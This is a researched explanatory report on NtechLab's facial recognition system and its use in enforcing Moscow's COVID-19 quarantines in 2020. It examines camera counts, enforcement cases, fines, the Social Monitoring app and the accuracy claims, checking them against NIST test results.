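# NtechLab's facial recognition and Moscow's COVID-19 quarantine enforcement in 2020

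## What was Moscow's facial recognition system when the virus arrived, and what did NtechLab supply?

In February and March 2020 the city of Moscow used a new network of facial recognition cameras to find people who had violated individual quarantine orders, which required them to stay indoors for 14 days because of possible exposure to the coronavirus. The police said in mid-March that they had caught about 200 violators with the cameras. Outside observers doubted that the system could do everything officials and developers claimed, and Russian activists feared that it would remain after the epidemic and be used against the opposition.

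Moscow's Department of Information Technologies (DIT) runs the cameras as part of Safe City, a programme that links public cameras to the police and other city services. NtechLab, a Russian company, was the lead developer of the facial recognition software.

### NtechLab and its owners

Artem Kukharenko, a graduate of Moscow State University's computing faculty, and the businessman Alexander Kabakov founded NtechLab in 2015. An early funding round raised $1.5 million. Impulse VC, a fund with reported ties to the billionaire Roman Abramovich, led the round, according to EWDN's *Russian billionnaire invests in face recognition technology*.

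In February 2016 NtechLab released FindFace, an app that took a photograph of a stranger and searched for the same face among some 200 million profiles on VKontakte, Russia's counterpart to Facebook (Light, 2019, *Russia Is Building One of the World's Largest Facial Recognition Networks*). The company presented the app as a revolution in dating. *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) describes a video in which a woman walks up to a cyclist in a park and already knows his name and age. In the same video, the founder, Kukharenko, says it would be interesting to build an algorithm that worked well with CCTV cameras, so he was already considering surveillance while FindFace was still a consumer app. Some users used it to expose and harass sex workers, according to *Moscow rolls out live facial recognition system* (RUSSOFT, 2020, reprinted from The Verge). In June 2018 NtechLab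 announced that it was closing the service to private users to concentrate on governments and companies, The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology* reported, but it kept the FindFace name for its commercial products.

When the pandemic began, NtechLab was a private firm in which the Russian state held a minority stake. In March 2018 Rostec, the state corporation that holds much of the country's defence industry, announced that it had acquired 12.5% of NtechLab plus one share, while an investment fund called NDF took 25% plus one share (Rostec, 2018). The announcement's subheading uses the word "control", but according to the text the founders remained the largest shareholders and continued to run the company. Light still gave Rostec's stake as 12.5% in November 2019.

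The ties look closer in later years, but that is not evidence of how close they were in 2020. Carlson and colleagues found that an Abu Dhabi fund and a Russian state fund invested $15 million in NtechLab that year. By 2024 the company belonged to a Cyprus company with eight shareholders, including a firm owned by a man who had headed Rostec's investment arm until December 2022. Kukharenko, who had spoken out against the invasion of Ukraine, told Carlson and colleagues that the founders no longer held shares. www1.ru's *FindFace Multi by NtechLab* (2026) describes the company as Rostec's "key asset", with its software in 77 regions.

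### How live facial recognition works

Police forces had run recorded footage through face-matching software for years before Moscow's system existed. Forbes' *Remember FindFace?* (2020) contrasts this slower, "archived" method with live recognition, in which software immediately compares every face passing a camera with a list of wanted faces.

An official first supplies a reference photograph of each person to look for, and these photographs make up the watchlist. The software then uses a neural network to convert each photograph into a template, a long string of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the network on millions of face images, adjusting its settings until it produces similar numbers for pictures of the same person and dissimilar numbers for pictures of different people.

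*Moscow court case challenges city's facial recognition use after launch* (Marrow, 2020) divides the work at the camera into detection and recognition. Detection means finding a face in the video frame. Recognition means turning that face into a template and comparing it with the templates on the watchlist. Each comparison gives a score for how alike the two faces are, and the system raises an alert if the score is at or above a threshold chosen in advance.

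With a low threshold *t*, the system misses fewer of the people on the list but produces more false matches, in which it mistakes a passer-by for someone else. A high threshold does the reverse. No setting removes both kinds of error, because lighting, angle or a scarf can make the same person look different from one camera to the next, and some strangers look alike.

ABC News' *How Russia is using facial recognition to police its coronavirus lockdown* gives the developers' account of the Moscow system, in which the software creates a temporary profile of every person who passes a camera, compares it with a watchlist and alerts a police command centre to any match. The article gives no figure for the match threshold, but it shows that the system scored its matches, because a journalist who bought an illicit search for his own face in 2019 received pictures of other people with a stated certainty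 of 67%. NtechLab's chief executive, Alexander Minin, told The Verge that alerts also went to designated officers' phones through an app called FindFace Security, according to RUSSOFT. The company stressed that the police, not the software, made the final identification, as Biometric Update's *Moscow launches live facial biometrics surveillance network NtechLab CEO calls world's largest* reported.

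The same system could also search stored footage. An officer could submit one photograph and search for earlier appearances of that face, which Kukharenko told ABC News took under ten seconds. The search could go back only as far as the city kept its video, normally five days. The Star Tribune reported in 2017 that this amounted to about 20 million hours of recordings at any one time.

The software handles every face on the list the same way, whether it belongs to a murder suspect, a missing child or a traveller under a quarantine order. The police had taken advantage of this before the pandemic. In August 2018 an officer in the Moscow metro stopped Mikhail Aksel, an activist in a small opposition party, and told him that the station's cameras had identified him as a wanted criminal. Aksel told Light that the profile on the officer's screen contained no charge or case number, but showed that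 an officer of the Interior Ministry's Center for Combating Extremism had added his name.

### From a pilot to a city-wide system

In remarks carried by the Star Tribune in 2017, the head of DIT, Artem Ermolaev, said that police officers could not get through all of Moscow's video by themselves and that the city needed artificial intelligence to help search it. In September of that year, the city connected more than 3,000 cameras to live facial recognition, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a ruling on a Moscow protester's arrest. The Bell puts the number at 1,500 and says the technology was first used earlier, at protests led by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny on 12 June 2017.

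Trials followed in the metro in the spring of 2018 and at that summer's football World Cup, where the software reportedly led to more than 180 detentions across the host cities. The Moscow Times (2019) reported in June 2019 that police had told the newspaper Vedomosti that 1,000 cameras in residential courtyards in the Moscow pilot had helped them catch 90 people since August 2017. That is about four a month. Trials at public events had led to another 152 detentions since March 2018, and those in the metro to up to ten a month.

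City officials judged this a success and planned a much larger system. In April 2019 the city's technology minister, Eduard Lysenko, said that the number of cameras with facial recognition would rise from 1,500 to 105,000 by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow's CCTV network to deploy facial recognition to 70 times more cameras*. The city had announced 3,000 in 2017, so perhaps officials were counting different things. A tender for the work came in May. In November Maxima Telecom, which provides Moscow's free public Wi-Fi, won a 1.15-billion-ruble contract to supply the servers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Public Wi-Fi Provider to Supply Moscow's Facial Recognition System* (2019).

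NtechLab's contract came last. The city awarded it in December 2019, and the system began operating in full on 1 January 2020, according to Marrow's report for Reuters. Later that month, Mayor Sergei Sobyanin announced that the technology was working "on a mass scale".

That last expansion was fast. Andrey Kaganskikh, the journalist who bought the search of his own face, told ABC News that only 3,000 cameras were connected at the time, and he published his findings in December 2019. If he was right, the system grew about 35-fold within a few months at most. The first quarantine orders came only weeks after the official launch, so Moscow had run a pilot for two years but had almost no experience of running the full network. Light (2020), in *Coronavirus Outbreak Is Major Test for Russia's Facial Recognition Network*, still called it "embryonic" on 25 March.

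### What the city paid for

Marrow found in state purchasing records that Moscow had spent or allocated at least 3.3 billion rubles ($53.3 million) for the project's hardware. NtechLab's software contract was worth 200 million rubles, equal to about 6% of that sum. The Bell gave a larger total of $120 million. That is close to the 7.5 billion rubles that the city had set aside for its video surveillance system, according to Biometric Update's *Hacked public Wi-Fi provider now in charge of facial recognition server network*. The larger figures probably cover ordinary surveillance as well as face matching.

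The equipment contract listed 258 servers and 16 Nvidia Tesla T4 graphics processors, chips suited to running neural networks, according to ABC News. The newspaper Kommersant calculated the planned storage at nine petabytes. If those 258 servers did all the matching for 105,000 cameras, each handled about 400 video streams. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether that was enough. The developers said they had designed the software to need little computing power. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose tests had included algorithms from NtechLab and a rival, VisionLabs, told ABC News that real-world speed depended mainly on how much computing power a city would buy.

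The city paid 200 million rubles for software that finds faces in the video, compares them with a database and notifies the police. According to Biometric Update, NtechLab said that it had written the software from scratch for Moscow instead of adapting its standard product, and that the software could run on hundreds of thousands of cameras at once. NtechLab did not supply the cameras, the servers or the watchlist, which was the authorities' responsibility. Minin said that his firm stored no private data.

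### Cameras on the wall and cameras that recognise faces

Press reports from early 2020 often confuse the number of surveillance cameras in Moscow with the number connected to facial recognition software. INCLO's *Russia*, an entry in a civil liberties network's pandemic tracker, gives 178,000 cameras as of mid-March. VICE's *Moscow is using coronavirus as an excuse* gives the same total and adds that only some of them had facial recognition. Loguinova-Yakovleva's report for the French news agency AFP, *For Moscow's quarantined, 100,000 cameras are watching* (2020), uses rounder figures for both. The 2017 row below comes from a DIT news release cited in Masri's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*.

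| Date | Cameras installed | Linked to face matching | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160,000 | more than 3,000 | Masri |
| April 2019 | 167,000 | 1,500 | Biometric Update |
| January 2020 | 175,000 | 105,000 | Marrow |
| February 2020 | not given | 105,000 | ABC News |
| Mid-March 2020 | 178,000 | not given | INCLO |
| 24 March 2020 | 170,000 | about 100,000 | Loguinova-Yakovleva |

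The February figure is the most reliable because it came from the head of video surveillance at DIT. It means roughly three in five of the city's cameras had facial recognition when the quarantine began. Light reported "almost 200,000" connected cameras in March, but that looks like the city's target for the whole network, which Marrow also gives as 200,000.

A source told Marrow that NtechLab's software was working in 105,000 cameras at the entrances to buildings. A camera at the door of an apartment block films everyone who uses that door, while one over a shop or a square films only the residents who happen to walk past. The cameras' locations therefore made the network far better suited to checking whether people stayed at home than its size alone would suggest.

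### Whose algorithm made the match?

Moscow also used other companies' algorithms, although Marrow describes NtechLab's contract as giving it "exclusive rights" to provide the video detection service. In January 2020 a DIT representative named VisionLabs and Tevian among the firms from which the city had bought temporary licences, according to Biometric Update. Staff of Moscow State University founded Tevian. VisionLabs was the stronger rival. The state-owned bank Sberbank had bought a quarter of it in 2017, and a VisionLabs executive later told Masri that Moscow had used the company's algorithm since the World Cup, well before NtechLab won the December contract.

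It is unclear how the city divided the work among the algorithms in 2020. The best description dates from 2022, when a company under the mayor's office published its maintenance contracts and the BBC's Russian service went through them. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's summary of the findings, *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022), the system started with three algorithms and the city later added a fourth, Kipod, from the Russian-Belarusian firm Synesis. DIT said that all four processed every video stream at the same time and a formula then combined their results.

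If Moscow already worked that way during the quarantine, NtechLab's software produced no match on its own. If the city gave different cameras or tasks to different suppliers, some matches may not have involved NtechLab. Either way, the police announcement in March 2020 that "the cameras" had caught somebody did not establish whose software had recognised the face.

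## How were the cameras used to catch people who left quarantine?

On 21 February 2020 Mayor Sobyanin wrote on his website that the city had issued about 2,500 two-week isolation orders to people arriving from China. The orders barred them from leaving their home or hotel, even if they had no symptoms. He wrote that "automated facial-recognition systems and other technology" would constantly check that they obeyed, as translated in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Deploys Facial Recognition in Mass Coronavirus Quarantine* (2020). Moscow had no known cases at the time. Russia had diagnosed three of its citizens, all passengers from the cruise ship Diamond Princess.

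The cameras were only one of the city's methods. In the same post Sobyanin described raids on hotels, flats and dormitories where officials thought Chinese nationals were staying, and called them "unpleasant but necessary". Metro staff, other transport workers, police and medics also helped to monitor arrivals, according to Meduza's *Moscow government uses new facial recognition system to enforce coronavirus quarantine*. Loguinova-Yakovleva reported that by late March the mayor said the authorities had contacts and work addresses for 95% of the people in quarantine after trips to high-risk countries. The police could therefore find out in several ways that someone had gone out, so a police visit does not by itself show that a camera had matched the person's face.

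### The quarantine order

Sanitary doctors, public health officials with the power to isolate people, were issuing individual isolation orders before the city had a general rule. The mayor introduced one on 5 March with decree 12-UM, *On the Introduction of a High-Alert Regime* (2020). Anyone who had been to a place with coronavirus cases had to report their return to a city hotline and obey any order to isolate. People coming from China, South Korea, Italy, Iran, France, Germany or Spain, or from other countries on a list kept by health officials, had to isolate at home for 14 days whether or not they received an individual order.

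The decree contains nothing about cameras or penalties. It defines isolation loosely, as staying away from work and classes and keeping visits to public places to a minimum, so taking out the rubbish would hardly break it. The individual orders could be much stricter, and at least one forbade its recipient to go out at all.

On 14 March the mayor extended isolation to everyone who lived with a person in quarantine (*On Amendments to the Mayor's Decree of 5 March 2020*). By 26 March the 14-day rule applied to people with mild symptoms, contacts of infected people and anyone returning from abroad, according to Human Rights Watch's *Moscow Silently Expands Surveillance of Citizens* (2020).

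### From the airport to the watchlist

Vladimir Bykovsky, a 32-year-old employee of a patent firm, landed in Moscow from South Korea in early March. He told ABC News that medics stopped the passengers, tested them for the virus and photographed each of them three times. Officials then put them on a quarantine watchlist.

The city probably also got photographs from sources other than the airport. Sarkis Darbinyan of Roskomsvoboda, a Russian digital rights group, told Light that, as far as the group knew, the authorities automatically added people's faces to the watchlist when they ordered them into quarantine. Some people under orders had passed through the airport without any checks, so the city would have needed to get their pictures elsewhere, perhaps from identity documents.

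NtechLab had no say over the watchlist. A company spokesperson said on 1 April that its client also decided who received the alerts, and referred questions about the network's use to DIT, according to the TASS article *Moscow's facial recognition cameras not fooled by masks, helmets, handkerchiefs*. Andrey Khrulev of Speech Technology Center, a firm that had installed face recognition in St Petersburg and other Russian cities, told ABC News that switching a system from finding criminals to finding quarantined travellers took two or three days if it was set up properly to begin with.

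### The alert and the police visit

After a few days at home without symptoms, Bykovsky took out his rubbish and went back inside. The police came to his door thirty minutes later. They told him that a camera on his building's front door had filmed him and that the facial recognition system had identified him and alerted them. He had assumed the camera was part of the intercom.

Of the individual cases, Bykovsky's has the most direct link to face matching, but the account relies entirely on his word and on what the officers chose to tell him. The speed of the visit is consistent with either a live alert or a phone call from a neighbour. ABC News reports no fine or court case.

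*Trapped in quarantine* (Borodikhin, 2020), an interview published by the independent outlet Mediazona on 5 March, describes the next steps. The passenger interviewed had flown from Milan on 23 February with a man who later fell ill. Nobody checked the passenger at Vnukovo airport. About a week later a hospital official rang, an ambulance crew came to take swabs, and the passenger was ordered to stay home until 8 March. A woman who gave her name as Rakova rang his girlfriend to arrange a test for her. Anastasia Rakova was the deputy mayor in charge of the city's coronavirus headquarters and was apparently making such calls from her own mobile phone.

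Around 3 March the passenger could fit no more rubbish into the building's chute, so he carried a bag to containers a few seconds' walk from the entrance. The next day someone called to ask whether he had violated anything. That evening a police major, whom he found "amazingly polite", brought written warnings for him and his girlfriend, who had not broken any rule. On 5 March the major returned with a colleague and wrote a report under part 1 of Article 19.5 of the federal Code of Administrative Offences, which punishes failure to obey a lawful order from a supervisory authority. A court was to set the fine.

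This case is better documented than Bykovsky's, but the evidence linking it to the cameras is weaker. An editorial note in the interview mentions a "facial recognition document" without describing its contents. The police told the passenger that their information had come from Rospotrebnadzor, the federal agency for public health and consumer protection, and that they had argued against reporting someone over a bag of rubbish. If a match had gone straight to a police command centre, as the developers described, officers would not have needed to hear about it from a health agency. Rospotrebnadzor may have been receiving the matches too, or somebody may have seen him.

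Two other reports of people caught taking out their rubbish may be about these same two men, so it would be risky to count them as separate cases. Light mentions a man the system identified when he had left home only to empty his bins. INCLO describes an unnamed resident who went out for two minutes and had a visit from the police about half an hour later, which closely matches Bykovsky's account.

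Borodikhin's other interviewee, a student at Moscow's Literary Institute, had trouble with the police, but there was no sign that cameras were involved. The student came back from China on 3 February and heard nothing about a quarantine until doctors and a police officer called on 15 February. The written order arrived on 17 February, when the 14 days were already up. At about 11 pm on 4 March, an officer came to the student's dormitory, photographed the student's passport, said the quarantine was ending that day and threatened a fine for having gone outside.

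### The Chinese woman in Sobyanin's post

The mayor had given his own example of a success on 21 February, but news organisations gave conflicting accounts of it. Meduza reported that a laboratory error gave a Chinese woman a false positive test result after she landed in Moscow, and that she then broke quarantine by meeting a friend in the hospital's yard. Loguinova-Yakovleva wrote that the woman tested positive and went to hospital, and that the cameras filmed her quarantined flatmate outside with a male friend. She added that the authorities quickly collected contact details for more than 600 of the woman's neighbours.

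In both versions, officials traced the taxi driver who had driven the woman from the airport. They could have found him by searching stored footage, and Kukharenko told ABC News that the police could use such searches to follow an infected person's movements. But officials could just as well have traced the taxi by its number plate as by a face. Neither version establishes that software, rather than a person looking at a screen, recognised whoever had met the friend, so the story is weak evidence for the automatic monitoring that Sobyanin was announcing.

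### Threats, fines and the new law of April 2020

According to Loguinova-Yakovleva, police warned people in quarantine that sneaking out could mean five years in jail, or deportation for foreigners. The only police report known in detail, against the Milan passenger, was for a much less serious offence.

At the start of April, the federal authorities introduced much heavier penalties. Schneider Group's *Liability for violation of the self-izolation period and spread of fake news* (2020), a consultancy's summary of the new law, lists a fine of 15,000 to 40,000 rubles for citizens who disobeyed a sanitary doctor's order during an epidemic. Violators could be imprisoned only if they caused mass illness, the threat of it, or death. The maximum sentence was two years if nobody died, five years for one death and seven for two or more.

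Criminal cases were rare nationwide. *Russian courts of general jurisdiction* (2022), by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political persecution, cites a count of at least 22 in the first two months of the pandemic. In one of the few that reached a verdict, a man in the Amur region who had twice left hospital got eight months' probation.

On 1 April, TASS reported that Moscow lawmakers had proposed using the existing cameras to identify quarantine violators and fining infected people 4,000 to 5,000 rubles if they left home or hospital. The city passed its law on 2 April, the day a stricter federal law came into force, according to Global Compliance News. The new Article 3.18.1 of the city's code set the fine for citizens at 4,000 rubles, or 5,000 for a repeated violation or one involving a vehicle.

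These fines were smaller than the federal ones but much easier to impose. OVD-Info found that under Article 3.18.1, either a city inspectorate issued the fine or the system did so automatically, and a court became involved only if the person complained. In March, two officers had gone to the Milan passenger's flat to write a report for a judge, but from April the city could fine a resident based on a recording.

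Lawyers objected to this simplified procedure. *Issues of the Legal Regulation of the Procedure for Bringing to Administrative Liability* (Nikulin and Rerikh, 2020) argued that federal law allowed it for automatically recorded offences only if the offence was in federal law, and Article 3.18.1 was not. The paper also argued that the procedure treated people as guilty without establishing fault. Russia's Supreme Court took a similar view on one point, saying that the federal code, not regional law, should govern violations of the high-alert rules. The Moscow City Court nevertheless rejected a challenge to the city's fines and the automatic way it imposed them.

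### A court accepts a camera match

One court ruling links a penalty to face matching more firmly than any of the interviews do. On 15 June 2020, Moscow's Preobrazhensky District Court decided the case of Ya. V. Elistratova, whom the city had penalised under Article 3.18.1 using facial recognition cameras at the entrances to residential buildings. Zhuravleva (2021), in *Problems of Holding Individuals Administratively Liable on the Basis of Data*, describes it as the first case in which someone questioned whether the match was reliable enough to serve as evidence.

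The court dismissed those doubts, holding that using the city's video surveillance to record an offence was compatible with the federal code. It stressed that the pandemic measures were exceptional. It also classed the data from the entrance cameras as biometric, a category that normally requires written consent. Another Moscow court had refused to do so in November 2019, when it threw out the activist Alyona Popova's lawsuit against facial recognition.

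The ruling is good evidence that the city punished people on the basis of facial recognition matches and that a judge accepted this, but it does not show that the match was correct. Zhuravleva does not say whether Elistratova was under an individual quarantine order or had broken the general self-isolation rule, and Article 3.18.1 covered both.

### Different tools for different people

General self-isolation, which began on 30 March, was much less strict than quarantine. Residents could still travel to work if they had to, shop nearby, walk a pet within 100 metres of home and take out household rubbish, according to the Russian emergencies ministry's *In Moscow, Residents May Not Leave Home Without Need* (2020). The errand that brought the police to Bykovsky's door would have been legal for his neighbours.

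Officials at first seemed ready to use the cameras on everybody, with plans to enforce the lockdown through phone tracking and the surveillance network, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. Medical Xpress' *Moscow rolls out mobile tech to enforce virus lockdown* (2020) noted that the "smart system" Sobyanin had promised initially sounded like a reference to facial recognition. But on 1 April the head of DIT, Eduard Lysenko, described a phone app for patients and scannable passes for everyone else.

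Sobyanin postponed the QR code passes on 2 April, while city hall said that police could stop drivers and ask where they were going, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Won't Require QR Code Coronavirus Lockdown Passes, for Now* (2020). The passes became compulsory for moving around the city on 15 April. *Pandemic in the (Un)smart City* (Orlova and Morris, 2021) recounts that the city also blocked the transport cards of residents over 65. ABC News reported that facial recognition was, for the time being, used only for people who had tested positive or whom the authorities considered high-risk.

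| People | Rule | Main means of control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals from abroad under quarantine orders | Stay indoors for 14 days | Facial recognition cameras, phone calls, police visits | ABC News; Borodikhin |
| COVID-19 patients at home | Stay indoors | Social Monitoring app | Medical Xpress |
| Residents over 65 | Go out only when necessary | Blocked transport cards | OVD-Info; Orlova and Morris |
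| Other residents | Go out only for permitted reasons | Police checks, digital passes from 15 April | The Moscow Times; OVD-Info |

Agora, a Russian human rights organisation, divided Muscovites slightly differently, into four categories, in a report summarised in Meduza's *Surveillance pandemic*. The "privileged", such as civil servants, police officers and journalists, moved about freely. "Regular" residents had to self-isolate. People "deprived of rights", including the over-65s, generally could not go out without a special reason. The "isolated", who had COVID-19 or another respiratory infection, could not leave home at all, and the city controlled them through Social Monitoring. Healthy travellers like Bykovsky do not fit well into this scheme, because they were confined as strictly as the patients but the city checked on them with cameras.

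The use of cameras and the app probably overlapped, at least for patients. On 14 April the city found that 213 people with confirmed COVID-19 had broken quarantine, fined them all and took them against their will to observation facilities. Meduza's *213 Moscow COVID-19 patients involuntarily hospitalized for violating quarantine* (2020) does not mention how officials found them, so their cases cannot be attributed to either the cameras or the app.

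### Social Monitoring and its fines

Officials released the Social Monitoring app at the end of March, withdrew it for repairs and brought it back in April. The app tracked the phone's location and, at random moments, asked users for an immediate selfie to prove that they had not gone out and left the phone at home. Some requests arrived in the middle of the night, and missing any request meant an automatic fine of 4,000 rubles, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Intrusive Tracking App Wrongly Fines Muscovites* (2020). People could also be punished for not installing the app.

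From 21 April, anyone with symptoms of a respiratory illness, including children, had to quarantine along with the people they lived with. Doctors gave them a form to sign, and its small print required them to install the app. Those who refused to sign risked forced hospitalisation.

Many of the people the city fined had not gone anywhere. Irina Karabulatova, a professor who had been bedridden for a year, was fined after a doctor saw her about a sore throat and she tried several times to install the app without success. Officials later cancelled the fine, according to Meduza's *Self-quarantined Moscow professor says she was fined for failing to install* (2020). Marina Khublarova, a mother of seven with COVID-19, got two fines for 30 April, the day an ambulance took her to hospital, including one for leaving her flat. She told Luxmoore, in *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance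 Network May Remain*, that the requests for selfies continued in the ward, where she switched on the lights at night to photograph herself. The Concord Monitor reported that Vladimir Perevalov took his selfies diligently and still received three fines.

By 20 May, 60,000 Muscovites had installed the app and the city had issued 53,000 fines through it. Lysenko put the total at 216 million rubles ($3.1 million), equal to about 54,000 fines of 4,000 rubles. Nearly a third of the people fined had been fined more than once. Human Rights Watch estimated that hundreds, if not thousands, of the fines were wrongful. Lysenko insisted that "no fines were issued by mistake", although the city had already cancelled Karabulatova's.

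All of these penalties were based on phone data and selfies, not street cameras, so they do not belong in any count of people caught by facial recognition. The app produced tens of thousands of fines within weeks, while the police had credited the cameras with catching about 200 violators by mid-March. By 22 July, Moscow's courts had received only 425 complaints about Social Monitoring fines, compared with 24,500 about fines for breaking the digital pass rules.

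## How many violators did officials say they caught, and does the evidence support them?

Moscow's police chief, Oleg Baranov, gave the best-known figure on 18 March 2020, when he told the city parliament that Safe City had identified "more than 200 citizens" who had broken quarantine. TASS's *CCTV cameras track down over 200 self-isolation violators in Moscow* (2020) quotes him praising the programme and its cameras, with no mention of face matching. Meduza's *Using surveillance cameras, Moscow police count more than 200 people at risk* (2020) also reports that he credited "street surveillance cameras".

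Other reports were more specific. Light wrote that facial recognition had identified the 200, and Loguinova-Yakovleva wrote that cameras with recognition software had found "almost 200". Human Rights Watch was more careful and wrote that Baranov "claimed" the number. According to ABC News, the authorities later said the system had caught "several hundred" people since March. That total probably includes many of Baranov's 200, so adding the two figures would count those people twice.

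The reporters may well have been right about the software, since the mayor had announced in February that automatic recognition would be used to check on people in quarantine. But the police also use Safe City simply to watch recordings. Kirill Shchitov, who chaired the city parliament's security commission, told TASS that footage from the network helped to investigate about 70% of offences. If an officer rang a traveller's doorbell, got no answer and then looked through the video from the entrance, Safe City would have "identified" a violator without face matching.

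### What the count leaves out

Baranov did not say how many people were on the watchlist, so we can't tell whether 200 violators was a large or small share of them. If the list held only the 2,500 arrivals from China whom the mayor had mentioned on 21 February, the share would be 8%. But by 18 March, the city had extended quarantine to arrivals from several European countries and everyone they lived with, and the first travellers had finished their 14 days. If 10,000 people had been on the list at some point by then, the share would be 2%.

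He also gave no figure for false alerts or for violators the cameras missed. To estimate the misses, the city would have needed an independent check, such as visits to a random sample of people in quarantine. The figure of 200 is not even a rough guide to how many people were going out. On 14 April alone, officials found 213 COVID-19 patients out of quarantine, according to Meduza, about as many as Baranov had credited to Safe City for nearly four weeks.

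### Eight wanted people, or more than 200?

In the same speech, Baranov said that Safe City cameras had helped solve 4,000 crimes in 2019 and that the police had detained eight wanted people. Eight is surprisingly low because, according to Light, officials were already saying by the summer of that year that the algorithms had led to the detention of more than 200 criminals.

*Moscow Police Detain Hundreds in 2 Years With Facial Recognition* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports 242 detentions from the courtyard and public-event trials, which roughly matches the earlier claim. A developer of the metro's separate system said it had helped catch hundreds more people, 62 of them on the federal wanted list.

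Different definitions could explain some of the gap. The trials ran for up to two years, while Baranov's figure covers one. He may have counted only people on a formal wanted list, and he may have left out the metro. Even so, the courtyard trial was averaging about four people a month, so it alone should have reached eight within two months. Baranov had no obvious reason to understate the results, since he was praising the system and said its efficiency was growing by 15–20% a year. At the very least, the police, DIT and the developers defined a success differently.

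If both figures are right, Safe City found 200 quarantine violators in a few weeks, 25 times as many as the eight wanted people it had found in a year. That is possible, because the network had grown from a few thousand cameras with facial recognition to 105,000, and officials had recent photographs and home addresses for many of the people in quarantine, whereas a wanted criminal might not be in Moscow. But the difference would also make sense if the 200 included people whom officers had found by other means and then confirmed on video.

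### One mistake in 15 million

NtechLab's chief executive, Alexander Minin, told Loguinova-Yakovleva that the probability of the company's algorithm making a mistake was "1 in 15 million". He did not say what kind of mistake he meant or what task the software was performing.

Suppose that he meant a false match. The claim could then refer to one comparison between two faces, or to one search of the whole watchlist. The difference is enormous. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), give the formula that connects them. If *p* is the chance of a false match in one comparison and the watchlist has *N* people, the chance that a passer-by who is not on the list sets off an alert is

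1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or approximately *N* × *p* when the result is small.

Moscow published neither the size of the watchlist nor the number of faces its cameras captured. The figures used here, only for illustration, are a watchlist of 2,500 people and 10 million captured faces a day, or about 95 for each of the 105,000 cameras.

| Meaning of "1 in 15 million" | Chance of a false alert per face | False alerts per day |
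|---|---|---|
| Per comparison | 1 in 6,000 | about 1,670 |
| Per search of the whole list | 1 in 15 million | fewer than one |

The 200 violators Baranov reported come to about eight a day if the monitoring began on 21 February. At that rate, on the first reading of Minin's figure, the police would have had to sort through some 200 false alerts for every real violator. On the second reading, nearly every alert would have been correct. Minin's figure therefore doesn't establish whether most alerts were correct.

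The number is also incomplete without a miss rate, because raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. Grother and colleagues therefore report both rates. They tested a version of NtechLab's algorithm that the company submitted on 6 January 2020, days after Moscow's full network began operating. With 640,000 people in the database and a threshold that let one search in 1,000 produce a false match, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the people it should have found. With 12 million people, it missed 10.2%, which was still the fifth-best result in the test.

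One false match per 1,000 searches of 640,000 people is roughly one per 640 million comparisons, so NtechLab's software could do much better than 1 in 15 million per comparison, at least with good photographs. At one per 640 million, the illustration above would produce about 39 false alerts a day, which a police force could handle. The per-search reading is much more demanding, since it implies one false match in 37.5 billion comparisons. Grother and colleagues found that miss rates climb steeply when the threshold is very strict, because some different people look almost the same.

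Kostas Perifanos, an artificial intelligence researcher in London, told Light that a much longer watchlist should not seriously affect accuracy. This is true of each comparison, but the formula shows that the number of false alerts grows with the list. With 25,000 people on it, the 1,670 false alerts a day would become about 16,700.

False matches are also unevenly spread over the population. The NIST report lists twins, siblings, and parents and children among their causes. A traveller's brother might live in the same flat, and until 14 March he could go out freely if he had no order of his own. If the system mistook him for the traveller, the alert would come from the camera at their shared front door, where an officer would expect to see the traveller.

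### A search in under ten seconds

Kukharenko's figure of under ten seconds per search is the company's most plausible claim. Grother and colleagues timed the January 2020 algorithm on a single processor core. It took 0.56 seconds to turn a photograph into a template and 0.18 seconds to compare the template with 1.6 million others.

Search times for NtechLab's earlier versions rose roughly in proportion to the size of the database. If the same holds here, and if Moscow stored 10 million templates a day, one core could search five days of templates in about six seconds and a month of them in about 34 seconds. Several cores would bring the longer search well under ten seconds. Creating the templates would occupy about 65 cores around the clock, which does not look excessive for a system with 258 servers. Finding the faces in so many video streams would take more computing power, and the load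 would rise at times of day when more people pass through doors.

### Faces behind masks

NtechLab said repeatedly that its software could recognise a face with up to 40% of it covered. A spokesperson told TASS that this applied to medical masks, headscarves and motorcycle helmets, and to faces seen in profile. Kukharenko told Light that the developers had Asian countries in mind, where masks were already common, and that wider use of masks should not make the system less effective. Neither said how often the software failed.

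*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) reports how well 89 pre-pandemic algorithms recognised masked faces. The researchers digitally drew masks on travellers' border photographs and compared each with an unmasked application photo of the same person. The threshold allowed one false match in 100,000 comparisons between different people. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that algorithms from three of Moscow's suppliers failed to match.

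| Mask (wide shape) | NtechLab | VisionLabs | Tevian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0.34% | 0.61% |
| Light blue, below the nose | 1.8% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| Light blue, typical position | 6.4% | 5.8% | 50.4% |
| Light blue, close to the eyes | 11.3% | 10.1% | not tested |
| Black, typical position | 8.4% | 6.6% | 61.8% |
| Black, close to the eyes | 13.5% | 12.8% | not tested |

NtechLab's algorithm had the lowest miss rate of all 89 on bare faces, and it still recognised more than nine in ten people wearing an ordinary blue mask. The masks closest to the eyes covered about 70% of the face, well above the 40% that the company advertised, so the evidence supports its basic claim. But the typical mask made misses about 19 times as frequent, which contradicts Kukharenko's suggestion that masks would make no difference. Masks slightly reduced false matches for most algorithms, so their main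 effect would have been to let violators go unnoticed.

Tevian's algorithm missed half of the people in ordinary blue masks. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that the city was combining its suppliers' results by 2022. If it was already doing so in 2020, its accuracy on masked faces depended on how much weight it gave each company, and can't be determined from NtechLab's score alone. Some developers' algorithms improved quickly after the pandemic began, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, so later software may have done better than the table suggests.

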